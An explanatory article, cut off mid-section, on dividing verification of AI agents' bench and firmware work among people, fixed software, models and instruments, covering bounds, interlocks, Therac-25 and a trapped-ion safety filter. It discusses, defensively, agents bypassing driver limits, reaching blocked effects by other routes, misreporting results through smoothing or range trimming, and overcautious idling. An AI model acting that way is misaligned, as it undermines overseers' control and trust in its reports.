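# Who checks the work of AI agents on physical equipment: dividing verification between people, machines and models in laboratories and embedded engineering

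## What an AI agent does at a bench, and what there is to check

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling software tools. At a laboratory or electronics bench, some of those tools control physical equipment, such as a pipetting robot, a furnace, a plate reader, or a probe that writes new firmware onto a circuit board. A person asks for a result in ordinary words, and the agent works out the steps, sends the commands, and reports what it found. Both the commands and the report can be wrong, and an error in one does not always show up in the other.

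Software that runs experiments is older than language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system to Jan Żytkow and colleagues in 1990. King's own later robots were Adam, which tested competing hypotheses about yeast genes, and Eve, which screened drug candidates. He regards Eve as the ancestor of the self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses experiments, automated equipment runs them, and the results guide the next choice. Under his definition, the laboratory must automate the choice of experiments and the interpretation of results as well as the handling.

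Language models changed how work gets into such a system. An early example, Coscientist (2023), combined language models with web and documentation search, code execution and laboratory automation to design and perform chemistry tasks. According to *AutoLabs*, a paper on a later system of the same kind, Coscientist's planner was built on OpenAI's GPT-4. It broke a synthesis goal into steps, looked up the hardware documentation, and sent commands to liquid handlers and to cloud laboratories (facilities that run experiments remotely). Newer systems still follow roughly the same sequence.

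### From a request to a measurement

The Chinese news report *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (新浪网, 2026) describes a commercial test for African swine fever virus run by AutoDNA, an agent-run molecular biology laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The system dissolves a freeze-dried powder in 42 microlitres of buffer, then adds 5 microlitres of sample and 3 of an activator that starts the reaction. It records the fluorescence immediately, then five more times, each after five minutes at 39 °C. One instruction in this protocol is to hold the sample at 39 °C for five minutes, then read the fluorescence. The details differ between systems, but on a generic automated bench this instruction passes through six stages, and an error can enter at any of them.

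1. The agent turns the request into a plan. The person may have typed only "test this sample for the virus", which leaves the volumes, the order and the timing open. This translation is hard for people too. At the US national laboratory PNNL (2026), a scientist and an engineer can spend weeks refining an experiment until the laboratory's robot, Big Kahuna, can conduct it. Some of the missing detail is very fine-grained. Cristian Ponce, who heads the automation company Tetsuwan Scientific, told Nature that a pipetting robot needs the viscosity of the liquid, the speed at which to draw it up and the exact position of the pipette, a remark relayed in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's New AI Lets Lab Machines Talk To Each Other*.

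2. The agent issues a tool call, which is one request to a piece of software, such as "set temperature, 39". Up to this point everything is text and nothing has moved. The value, the unit, the device or the order can be wrong. In one AutoDNA experiment, the generated code would have read the fluorescence before the sample container was in the instrument; a simulation exposed the mistake. The call can also reach the wrong world altogether. In Strands Robots, a software library from Amazon Web Services, the same agent code drives a simulated arm or a real one depending on a single argument, `mode="real"`, as Strands Agents' *Robots working together* explains.

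3. A driver, the software that translates between a computer and a device, converts the call into the device's own commands. A driver can apply the wrong conversion or an outdated offset. It can also return "OK" when the device has received a command, which an agent may take to mean that the device has finished.

4. The device acts on the sample. Here the failures are mechanical and chemical: the lid isn't seated, the tip is blocked, the well is empty.

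5. A sensor takes a reading and the number travels back. The sensor measures conditions where it sits, so a thermometer in a metal block reports the temperature of the block, and the liquid in the tube may lag behind it. A bubble in the light path changes a fluorescence reading without any fault in the reader.

6. The agent interprets the number and either carries on or reports. It can attribute a correct reading to the wrong cause. When protein samples foamed, researchers at the drug company Genentech had to guide Anthropic's model Claude to recognise a physical failure where it had seen a software bug, as Anthropic itself recounts.

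A self-driving laboratory uses the results of each experiment to plan the next, so if a result is misread, the next experiment may run without error but rest on a false premise.

Embedded engineering, writing software for the small computers inside devices, follows the same steps with different tools. The agent edits source code, a compiler turns it into firmware, a programmer tool writes ("flashes") the firmware to the board, the board restarts, and a log or an instrument reading comes back. Engineers call this hardware-in-the-loop work when the real device stays connected and its measured behaviour feeds back into development. The compiler checks that the code is valid in its language, but it cannot check whether pin 12 on this particular board goes to an indicator light or a motor.

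### Actions, claims and three separate questions

An AI agent at a bench takes actions and makes claims. An action changes the physical world, such as by heating a block, moving an arm or flashing a board. A claim is a statement the agent makes about the world or its own work, such as "the sample reached 39 °C" or "the sample contains the virus". A bad action can do damage before anyone reads about it, while a bad claim does damage later, when somebody relies on it.

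At the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, robots mix, bake and scan powders around the clock. Its researchers reported in Nature in 2023 that the laboratory had autonomously made dozens of new materials within days. A correction followed after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*. The doubts concerned what the products were, so they would have remained even if the robots had handled every crucible perfectly.

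Any piece of bench work raises three questions. Is it safe for people and equipment? Did the equipment do what the person asked? Does the result mean what the agent says it means?

In the swine fever test, safety depends on whether the heater stays within its range and whether the arm can strike an open lid. The agent did as asked if 42, 5 and 3 microlitres reached the tube and the tube spent the full five minutes at 39 °C in every round. A rising fluorescence curve supports the interpretation "this sample contains the virus" only if nothing else would have made the curve rise, and a trace of material carried over from another tube might.

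Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. A run in which the heater never switched on is safe but tests nothing. A run can follow the request exactly and still mislead, because the request left out the control sample that would have revealed contamination. An agent can also reach the right conclusion from a run that skipped a step. Safety has to be checked before the command reaches the device, while nobody can judge what a result means until the run has produced one.

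### How physical work differs from software work

Most experience with AI agents comes from programming, and some habits learned there work badly at the bench. A programmer whose agent breaks something can usually restore an earlier version. At the bench, nobody can remove 3 microlitres of activator from a reaction that has started. Flashing a board is often reversible, but reflashing can't repair a connected part that a wrong output voltage has destroyed.

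Repeating a physical test can also use up the sample. A failed software test can run again on identical input in a few seconds, but a repeat of the virus test uses another 5 microlitres of a sample that may be small and irreplaceable. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* contrasts biology, where progress depends on experiments that take time and money, with mathematics and parts of physics, where computation alone can verify an idea. Checking a biological result takes time and money too, since a second measurement may need a second sample.

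The state of the apparatus can also be hard to determine. A program can list every file in a folder, but an agent at a bench has only what its sensors and cameras return, and these may miss something that matters, such as a cracked tube or a reagent left out of the fridge overnight. At the A-Lab, a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an ingredient that has run out stops the work, and the robots cannot always reset themselves. When this happens at night, a graduate student gets an alert, logs in and looks through the laboratory's cameras. Those failures are visible, but a pipette that draws up air may not stop the work, and the code finishes without an error because every command in it was valid.

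Physical processes also continue while the agent is thinking. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, expects language models to become competent at general-purpose robot control quite soon, but he lists delay between commands and lower reliability than established robotic systems as present limitations. A delay of a few seconds is harmless for a furnace that takes an hour to heat up, but it matters a good deal for an arm that has started to push against something.

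Bench work is easier to check in one respect. King argues that science suits AI because nature is honest, meaning that the physical world isn't trying to deceive the experimenter, even if observations are noisy and models incomplete. That seems right for the step from the world to the instrument, but it doesn't assure us that the agent reports the instrument's data accurately.

### The Model Hardware Standard

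Until recently, each laboratory that wanted an agent to run its instruments had to build its own connections, because manufacturers use different software and protocols. An older initiative, SiLA (Standardisation in Lab Automation), had produced common standards for instruments, but they were not designed specifically for AI agents, as the Model Hardware Standard (MHS) is. Anthropic developed MHS with HHMI Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia, and opened it as a research preview on 27 August 2026, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with new way for scientists*. It works with any company's language model and any device that has a programming interface, but a fair amount of existing equipment has none.

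MHS centres on a standardised driver with two basic commands. "Read" obtains a value from a device (get temperature) and "write" changes one (set temperature). Each device also broadcasts its identity in a common format, so that agents and other devices can find it on a network. Writes will mostly be actions and reads will mostly be harmless, but some measurements use up the sample, and a read that makes an instrument draw in a plate also moves the plate.

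The driver also holds information about the device that isn't evident from its code. Users write this information in plain language in fields called tags, or let an agent interview them about their set-up and fill in the tags. Anthropic gives the example of a robot arm's weight, which matters for moving the arm safely but might otherwise exist only in a paper manual or in someone's memory. From the tags, the driver generates a reference file listing what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust, and which safety limits will be enforced. The file covers the device's general characteristics, so it won't record that a particular plate is warped, and an error in a tag can carry over into it. Anthropic's description of the file as containing everything the agent needs to know to operate the device therefore looks optimistic.

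According to Strands Agents, devices under MHS declare their bounds, interlocks and emergency stops, and agents work within these by default. A bound is a fixed numerical limit on a setting, enforced by software or hardware outside the agent. An interlock is a mechanism that blocks or stops equipment in an unsafe condition, regardless of the command. Anthropic's announcement does not specify whether the driver or the device itself refuses a command that exceeds a limit. If only the driver does, an agent that can reach the device by another path could bypass the limit.

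An agent can operate MHS devices through the Model Context Protocol (an open standard from 2024 for connecting models to software and data), typed commands in a terminal, or code files. Code files help when the agent reasons slowly, because the devices can run a stored sequence without waiting for the agent at each step. In Anthropic's tests, Claude nudged a laser, looked through a camera to see where the beam had gone, and repeated this until it could write a script that aligned the laser in a single command. The script is deterministic, meaning that it follows the same rules each time. Those rules reflect the agent's judgement about that laser when it wrote the script, including anything it misunderstood.

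MHS is still a preview, and laboratories and manufacturers apply for access. Anthropic intends to make the standard open source later and to publish findings from the preview with it. Most of the evidence so far on how well it works consists of accounts from Anthropic and its partners, including Genentech, Carnegie Mellon University and the quantum computing company QuEra. There is even less evidence for embedded boards. Raspberry Pi, which makes small low-cost computers, is adding support to some of its products after successful tests with a camera driver.

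### How far agents have got

Agents now run long and complicated experiments. Scientific American reports that earlier in 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected a language model to an automated laboratory, which ran more than 36,000 reactions and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40% compared with a published benchmark. AutoDNA, which appeared in Nature on 4 November 2026, used a wider variety of equipment, with more than 20 types of instrument under one system.

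In AutoDNA, a central planning agent assigns work to other agents that search the literature, manage reagents, design protocols, write code and control hardware. Like MHS, the system hides the details of each instrument behind simple plain-language operations, such as "transfer" and "mix" for a pipette. Its developers call these operations atomic services. In the longest demonstration, the system encoded digital data as DNA sequences, synthesised 78 strands, stored them, sequenced them and decoded the result. The cycle took about 203.5 hours and 11,382 hardware operations, and it recovered the original data exactly, as 江 (2026) also reports in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*.

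During the storage run, people mainly cleared away waste and restocked supplies when the system prompted them. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that they did considerably more across the whole project: they built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations were limited to nucleic acids and involved no manipulation of cells or animals.

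Exact recovery is strong evidence because anyone can compare the recovered file with the original. It is weaker evidence about the individual steps, since DNA storage schemes normally include redundancy so that the decoder can tolerate some lost or damaged strands. Most experiments have no correct answer known in advance. In another demonstration, for example, AutoDNA searched for better conditions for making DNA with enzymes and reached an average yield of 97.8% per step, about as good as the published results of human experts. Confidence in that figure depends on how the yield was measured.

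The storage run averaged one hardware operation roughly every 64 seconds for eight and a half days. Suppose, for illustration, that each operation had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of going wrong. A run of that length would contain about 1.1 faulty operations on average, and around a third of such runs would finish without any.

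## Dividing the checks between people, fixed software and the agent

Nobody can watch every operation in a run as long as AutoDNA's, so software or the agent has to do most of the checking. Whoever sets up the bench decides who or what does each check. Most benches have five kinds of checker: the agent that did the work, a second language model, fixed software (code that applies the same rule every time and that the agent can't edit), an independent instrument, and a person.

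### What each checker can catch

The agent can check work with the least extra effort, because it already has the plan and the data. AutoLabs, the PNNL system that turns a scientist's request into instructions for the robot Big Kahuna, passes each draft protocol back to the language model with a checklist that includes consistent units, transfers between plates and delay times. According to R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*, guided checks improved the correctness of the procedure. Unguided checks caught more errors in chemical amounts but sometimes introduced redundant additions of water. The researchers tested 20 configurations, ten runs each, on five benchmark experiments. The physical robot fully executed only two of the five, so the results are mainly evidence about the quality of the instructions rather than the robot's handling of liquids.

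Self-checking is weakest where the agent has misunderstood the situation, because it brings the same misunderstanding to the check. noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a digest of the accounts by Anthropic's partners, describes an example from Genentech. Claude responded to a bubble error by retrying in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. The error code was correct, but Claude needed a person to tell it to move to a clean well and mix less. It then did so for the rest of the run.

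A second model doesn't start with the first one's conversation or the assumptions that built up in it. At QuEra, four fresh instances of Claude took turns improving a script that recovers a laser's lock (its hold on one exact frequency). One proposed a change, another wrote it, a third ran it, and a fourth read the log. But all four had the same training. noze reports that Claude could not diagnose faults in QuEra's physical hardware, and there is little reason to expect another instance to do better. A model from a different developer may have different blind spots, but it would still be reading the same log.

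Fixed software can respond within milliseconds, and nothing in a prompt will change its output. But it catches only errors that someone anticipated and wrote a rule for. A limit on laser power will stop an agent from bleaching a sample, but it won't stop the agent from using the wrong sample.

An independent instrument can check an agent's claim by measuring the physical result. QuEra's laser lock depends on 12 interacting control settings, and over 363 experiments and 16 unattended hours Claude cut the residual error from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts. In a well-designed check, a specialist then retuned the same laser from scratch without seeing Claude's result, and a phase noise analyser measured the laser under both sets of settings. The essay *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* points out that Anthropic described the improvement as roughly tenfold, while QuEra reported a fivefold cut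 in residual frequency noise. The two figures may describe different quantities, but an optimiser's results often look best when measured by the quantity it was optimising.

People can notice things that nobody listed. When Tetsuwan Scientific measured 9,143 dispenses to improve its model of pipetting precision, the company found that roughly a third of the variation came from evaporation at the edges of the plates, not pipetting. But people are slow and aren't always available. At QuEra, Claude often stopped for confirmation before any action it judged even slightly risky, and some experiments sat idle all night. A person can also be involved without checking anything. When a camera at Tetsuwan detected bubbles in a tube, the system messaged an operator just to carry the tube to a centrifuge and back.

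### Criteria for choosing

If a step can't be undone, the check has to come before the action, and it shouldn't rest on the agent alone. For example, an agent may reflash a board freely, but it should not choose the voltage on a connected part, because the wrong voltage can permanently damage the part.

If an error would otherwise go unnoticed, as when a pipette draws up air, somebody has to add a measurement that would expose it, such as weighing the plate before and after dispensing.

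**What do the check and the error cost?** A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the probability of the error, d the chance that the check catches it, L the loss this prevents, and c the cost of the check. Take a plate worth $400, a 2% chance of error and a check that catches 80% of errors. The check is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $400 = $6.40 per plate, which justifies a camera but probably not ten minutes of a technician's time. If the plate holds a sample that the laboratory values at $10,000, the same check is worth $160. These numbers are invented, and in practice p is the hard one to estimate. Costs also differ enormously between computer and bench. Zihao Song, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, puts the computational design of a protein at about $0.01 and its test at the bench at roughly $100 plus a week of labour. At those prices it makes sense to check a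 design several times before anyone builds it.

**How fast must the decision be?** Some electrical faults do their damage in under a millisecond, too fast for a person or a language model to respond. A chemical reaction that changes over several minutes leaves time to send someone a phone message.

**Who has the knowledge?** Often it is one technician, who remembers that the third heater runs hot.

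The last two criteria often conflict, because a decision may require a technician's knowledge but have to happen in a millisecond. Usually the person decides in advance, and fixed software or a circuit applies the decision. Most bounds are human judgements stored this way, and they go out of date when the equipment changes.

### Levels of automation

Engineers had to divide tasks between people and machines in cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed dividing an automated task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. The designer gives each function its own level of automation on a scale from 1 to 10. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves,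 and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. To choose a level, the designer first considers the effects on the operator, such as workload, complacency and loss of skill, and then the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its errors.

*Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation* (Helleckes, Putz and colleagues, 2026) applies a simpler scale, used for self-driving laboratories, to work such as growing engineered cells. The scale runs from level 0, no autonomy, to level 5, an "AI scientist", and the paper places most current bioprocess automation at levels 1 and 2. The older scheme is more useful at a bench than a single level for the whole laboratory, because it can describe an agent that collects and analyses data by itself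 while a person makes the decision.

Both scales are harder to apply to agents that choose their own actions. A designer can assign a level only to decisions she has foreseen. An agent that needs approval to raise a temperature might get a similar effect by lengthening the incubation, which nobody classified. The level can also change between development and use. Agents wrote QuEra's laser recovery script with a great deal of freedom, but the script, which succeeded in 695 of 700 trials, runs without a language model. Level 7 also depends on the computer informing the person accurately. An agent's report may be wrong, so it needs its own check.

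### Two arrangements on the same interface

Two early pilots of the Model Hardware Standard show that the interface does little to determine how checks are divided. At Carnegie Mellon University, a team connected a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and several cameras across three computers, and put an agent in charge of the equipment. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* identifies the agent as Claude Opus 4.8. Writing the drivers and producing a finished curve took about eight hours, whereas a vendor's integration typically takes weeks.

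The team first induced six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. This is encouraging, but six faults are a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, a system that blocks only 61% of faults would stop all six about one time in 20. The team instead picked them by hand, and all six are conditions that a program can check for before a run starts.

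The agent then ran a serial dilution, which measures the response to progressively weaker concentrations of a substance, here a coloured dye standing in for a drug candidate. With a top concentration of 200 µg/mL, the readings saturated and R², a measure of how closely a fitted curve follows the data (1 is a perfect fit), was below 0.9. The agent rejected the curve, discarded the plate and reran the experiment on a fresh one with a top concentration of 100 µg/mL. The second curve fitted well and the agent accepted it, with no person taking part at any point.

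Carnegie Mellon had designed the workflow to allow this, and an expert would probably have done the same. But *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* argues that the agent was using three separate permissions, and that the published account doesn't describe how anyone set the limits of each.

- Judging data means deciding that a curve is too poor to accept. A person can fix the criterion beforehand, and the rejected data should survive so that someone can review the decision.
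- Spending material means throwing away one plate and using another. The natural limit is a number of plates, and it matters far more when the plates hold a rare sample.
- Changing a parameter means running a different experiment from the one a person requested. The limit here is a range, such as any top concentration between 50 and 200 µg/mL.

A laboratory can grant any of these without the others. An agent might reject the curve and stop, or repeat the plate at the original concentration.

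Using a dye also makes the parameter change look safer than it would be in a real study. If a dye's curve flattens at the top, the reader has probably reached its limit, and a lower concentration fixes that. In a drug study, the flat top may be the drug's maximum effect, which is part of what the experiment is meant to find. An agent that trims the range until R² passes 0.9 could cut that maximum out of the data and report a better fit.

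At the University of Washington, Song connected six instruments in under a week and gave the agent a narrower role. It supervises qPCR, a method that copies a target DNA sequence through repeated heating and cooling while an instrument tracks the amount by fluorescence. The agent watches the curve, identifies the pattern, and asks the researcher whether to stop or continue. If the researcher chooses to stop, the agent halts the reaction and moves the instrument to a 4 °C hold. Anthropic's one-sentence summary of the pilot leaves out the researcher's decision. It mentions only that the agent halts the procedure at the right moment, which could equally describe a fully autonomous system.

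By Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's classification, the Washington agent is highly automated in acquiring and analysing information and is at about level 5 for the decision. The Carnegie Mellon agent was highly automated in all four functions. Both choices look reasonable, because a plate of dye is cheap, while a stopped reaction may be hard to restart and the researcher knows what the DNA is for. The Washington arrangement depends on a quick reply, since a qPCR cycle usually takes a minute or two. A laboratory that copies it should decide in advance what happens when nobody answers.

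### How much to leave to people

People disagree about who should hold these permissions in general. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) proposes that scientists set goals and constraints, agents help to plan and coordinate, and instruments return evidence that a machine can check. People would then verify and interpret the results and make the high-consequence decisions. The paper argues that each step should leave proof that it happened, because silent failures, gradual drift, contamination, sample mix-ups and ambiguous instructions can all ruin a sound plan without stopping the run. But such evidence covers only what somebody chose to measure. For example, a record of every volume that Tetsuwan's pipettes delivered would not, by itself, have revealed the evaporation.

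Helleckes and colleagues consider sustained human oversight the most practical near-term approach for bioprocessing, because some steps can't be automated, others occur too rarely to justify the expense, and the failure rates of AI planning tools in production are still unclear. They also warn that an unattended laboratory could make a virus more harmful, though they consider this unlikely. They want explicit tiers that separate what a system may suggest from what it may do, and a mandatory human check whenever a measurement falls outside its expected range. One objection is that people who receive many requests start approving them by reflex, and that work has to wait while people sleep. Another is that a range check misses errors that produce values within the expected range, such as contamination in the swine fever test.

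Le Cong, an associate professor at Stanford and co-founder of the company LabOS, told the trade magazine GEN that he would "elevate humans to setting destinations" and leave the driving to machines. He cites a 68% lower crash rate per mile for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers, though nobody has published a similar figure for laboratory agents. He also cites a 2016 survey in which about 70% of scientists could not replicate other people's experiments, a problem he attributes largely to details that a machine can repeat exactly. This is a strong case for automating the handling but a weaker one for automating the judgement, because a researcher usually doesn't know what the right answer looks like, whereas a passenger can see whether the car has arrived. The A-Lab's disputed materials are an example of this difficulty in research.

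Cong's own position is more cautious than the slogan. He leaves interpretation, constraints and risk to scientists, and he recommends telling the agent that any action not stated in the protocol needs human approval. This default covers actions nobody foresaw, but an instruction in a prompt works only if the agent follows it. A language model has run a very large campaign in Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory, but the company's founders also told Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) that people must still supply the questions and constraints.

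The positions share goals and constraints, and differ mainly in interpretation and in how often a person should step in. No trial has compared them on the same work. A fair trial would use a laboratory's current practice as its baseline, including tired staff and plate changes at 4 a.m., rather than an ideal scientist. A laboratory needn't adopt one position for everything, since applying the criteria leads to different answers for different steps of the same job.

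### An agent tuning motor-control firmware

Motor-control firmware adjusts the voltage on a motor thousands of times a second so that the speed follows a target. The agent's job is to find good gains, the numbers that set how strongly the firmware reacts to an error in speed. QuEra's laser tuning is a similar problem with better documentation. A reasonable division of the checks would be:

| Matter to check | Checker | Who or what decides | Main reason |
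|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum current, voltage and speed | Engineer, using the motor's data sheet | Person, before work starts | Nobody can undo a burnt winding |
| New gains in the source code | Compiler and simulation | Agent | Cheap and easy to reverse |
| Correct board, motor at rest before flashing | Fixed software | Fixed software | Simple rule, costly mistake |
| First spin after a change to the controller's structure | Engineer at the bench | Person | Needs knowledge of this particular rig |
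| Current during each trial | Cut-off circuit | Cut-off circuit | Too fast for anyone else |
| "Overshoot fell from 12% to 4%" | Separate speed sensor and a locked analysis script | Person, after comparing the readings | The error might not show |
| Use outside the test bench | Tests at loads and temperatures absent from the tuning | Person | A failure would affect other people |

The current limit comes first because the fault is fast. Suppose a firmware bug puts the full 24 volts across a stationary motor with a winding resistance of 0.5 ohms and an inductance of 0.5 millihenries. The current climbs towards 24 / 0.5 = 48 amps with a time constant of one millisecond, and passes a 10-amp limit after about 0.23 milliseconds. An agent's next tool call may be seconds away, so the cut-off has to be a circuit, or firmware that the agent can't rewrite.

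Within that limit the agent can try gains freely, and asking a person to approve each set would add delay and very little safety. Approval is more useful for changes to the controller's structure. Reversing the sign of the feedback, for example, makes the motor accelerate away from its target, and an engineer at the bench knows whether the shaft is attached to anything.

The overshoot claim needs a separate sensor because the agent may be reading the speed through firmware that it has edited. If it smooths the speed signal more heavily, the reported overshoot shrinks even though the shaft moves as before. This could happen without any intent to mislead, since smoothing is a normal part of tuning. A second sensor on the shaft would reveal the discrepancy, as would a version of QuEra's blind test in which an engineer tunes the motor independently and the same instrument measures both results.

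### An agent running an overnight chemical screen

A chemical screen tests many compounds for an effect on a biological target, usually in plates with hundreds of small wells. Here the screen runs overnight with nobody in the building, so people can make decisions only before or after the run.

| Matter to check | Checker | Who or what decides | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds and hazardous combinations | Chemist, with a database search | Person, the evening before | Nobody can undo a bad mixture |
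| Volumes, units and order of steps | Agent's checklist, then a calculation in fixed software | Person, who approves the plan once | Errors are cheap to fix before the run |
| Plate present, correctly turned, right barcode | Camera and scanner | Fixed software | A swapped plate would not show later |
| Quality of each plate | Control wells | Fixed rule | The criterion is well established |
| Repeating a failed plate | Counter of spare plates | Agent, up to an approved number | Limited material |
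| A new concentration or incubation time | Chemist, reading the agent's proposal | Person, the next morning | Results must stay comparable |
| Compounds that appear to work | Second test with a different kind of signal | Person | False positives are common |

Screening already has a fixed rule for plate quality. Each plate carries positive controls, which should give the full effect, and negative controls, which should give none. Software combines them into a figure called Z′:

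Z′ = 1 − 3(σ₊ + σ₋) / |μ₊ − μ₋|

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average signals of the positive and negative controls, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. With averages of 1,000 and 200 and standard deviations of 50 and 30, Z′ is 0.70. If noise raises the positive controls' standard deviation to 110, Z′ falls to about 0.48. In Technology Networks' *Tackling Assay Development Failures in High-Throughput Screening*, Matthew Lloyd of the University of Bath says that laboratories rerun any plate with a Z′ below 0.5.

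Like the Carnegie Mellon agent, this rule rejects data and uses a fresh plate without human input, but it doesn't change the concentration and gives the agent no discretion. However, Z′ depends only on the control wells, so a blocked tip that serves only compound wells won't affect it. Z′ is also harder to interpret in complex tests on living cells, where a person may need to look at the plate.

The number of spare plates depends on the usual failure rate. If each of the screen's 40 plates has an independent 5% chance of failing, four spares will be enough on about 95% of nights, ignoring repeats that also fail. Consecutive failures probably share a cause, such as a spoiled reagent, and more repeats would only waste plates. A sensible limit is therefore four spares in total, with no further repeats after two consecutive failures.

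A change of concentration can wait until morning. If the agent halves the concentration after plate 20, compounds on later plates get an easier or harder test than those on earlier ones, which makes the ranking less meaningful. The agent can record its proposal and continue with the remaining plates unchanged, which avoids QuEra's idle nights and leaves the decision to a person.

The apparent successes need the most human attention. A large compound screen typically produces thousands of them, and some are false because the compounds clump together, generate reactive forms of oxygen or interfere with the fluorescent signal. Measuring at wavelengths above 500 nanometres reduces the fluorescent interference. Public filters flag molecules that tend to interfere with tests, but they miss some and wrongly flag others. An agent can apply the filters and rank the remaining compounds, but it can't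 tell from the original readings alone whether a compound acted on the target or on the test. A second test therefore has to use a different kind of signal, and a chemist should choose which compounds go into it.

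## Setting limits and interlocks the agent cannot change

A circuit enforces the current limit on the motor bench, so the limit holds even if the agent is wrong about the motor. Every protective layer should work without depending on the agent being right. One way to test a layer is to imagine that the agent sends the worst possible command at the worst moment and mistakenly reports that all is well. A cut-off circuit would still work. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never exceed 60 °C", would fail the test, as would a limits file that the agent can edit or a check that relies on a temperature the agent typed in.

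An agent should not be able to change its own limits, even if it isn't hostile, because it can reason badly or take in misleading text from a log or an error message. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a protective system at Duke University and the University of Maryland designed for this kind of agent.

### The layers, from the device outward

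The layers nearest the device are the hardest for software to get around, but they are also the crudest.

Physical interlocks act through a switch, relay, fuse or valve. A door switch that breaks a laser's power circuit works even if every computer in the room has crashed. Electron microscopes have limit switches on the stage, and pressure vessels have rupture disks, which burst at a set pressure without any control system. An emergency stop is also a physical interlock if its button cuts the power through its own wiring, unlike a stop button on a web page, which only sends a command. An emergency stop still needs somebody nearby to press it, and some processes are not safe with the power off.

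Firmware inside an instrument can reject a setting, or clip it to a maximum, whichever computer sends the command. For example, a heater controller can reject settings above 110 °C, and a radio module can cap its transmit power. In most laboratories the agent can't change this firmware. In embedded engineering, the agent's job may be to rewrite the firmware, so the limit belongs in a circuit, as on the motor bench, or on a separate chip that the agent can't flash.

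Drivers can also enforce limits. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) describes a server for electron microscopes that compares every request with fixed ranges before it calls the manufacturer's software. When an agent was told to tilt the stage to 95°, it issued the command, but the server refused because the maximum is 80°. The agent then reported the refusal and proposed an angle within range. The paper calls this "bounded execution" rather than safety, and lists hardware interlocks, operator approval and facility policy as separate layers. The tests used only a simulator. As with the Model Hardware Standard, driver limits apply only to commands sent through the driver.

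Simulating commands before running them can catch errors that limits on individual settings would miss. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a Google system that keeps a running model of everything on a pipetting robot's deck. Before the robot moves, VERID copies the model and runs the agent's commands on the copy. In one test, an agent tried to lower all eight tips of a pipetting head into a trough. The simulator rejected the command because eight tips need at least 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long, and the agent changed its plan to use seven. This check only works if the model is accurate. If a colleague swaps the trough without telling the system, the simulation will approve moves based on the old one.

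The outermost layer is permissions, which determine the tools the agent has, the accounts it can use and the machines it can reach over the network. The most reliable way to prevent an action is to give the agent no tool for it. Permissions also protect the other software layers, since an agent with administrator rights on the control computer could edit the limits, restart the filter or send commands directly to the device. It might do so while trying to fix an unrelated fault.

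### Therac-25

The best-known failure of this kind happened decades before language models. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation in 1993.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with an electron beam directly, or use a much stronger beam to produce X-rays, which required a metal target in the beam's path. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam if the parts were in the wrong positions. On the Therac-25, the manufacturer left much of this protection to software, some of it carried over from the older machines.

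One of the faults occurred when an operator corrected an entry within about eight seconds, which could leave the machine set partly for one treatment and partly for the other. The Therac-20's software contained the same fault. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that his Therac-20 tended to blow fuses when new students used it, and traced this to their unusual edits. Nobody was hurt, because the hardware stopped the beam.

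Good interlocks were part of the reason the Therac-20 ran for years without incident, though its record had looked like evidence of good software. People can easily make the same mistake with an agent that runs for six months behind a set of bounds without breaking anything. Before anyone loosens a bound, they should count how many commands it blocked, because 40 blocked commands would justify a very different decision from none.

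The Therac-25 case doesn't rule out all protective software, though it is sometimes told as if it did. In *Functional Safety* (2026), Lundteigen recalls that many engineers in the 1980s doubted whether programmable controllers could replace hardwired relays in safety systems. They worried that software faults could stay hidden for years and that software was too easy to modify. Industry has since found ways to use programmable controllers for safety, in dedicated systems separate from the software that runs the process. Unlike relays, these controllers can report their own faults. On the Therac-25, the software that set up the treatment was also the main protection against setting it up wrongly.

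### The Duke and Maryland filter, step by step

The trapped-ion system that Wang and colleagues described in June 2026 is the most thoroughly documented example of limits on an agent that writes its own code. An ion trap holds charged atoms in an electric field so that lasers can cool and measure them. The equipment is expensive, and some of it is easy to damage. The agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes control scripts from scratch, and a program called the safety filter allows or blocks each one.

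1. The agent submits a script as a tool call. Its connection leads only to the filter, and the team disabled command shells and other ways of using that connection to reach further into the network.

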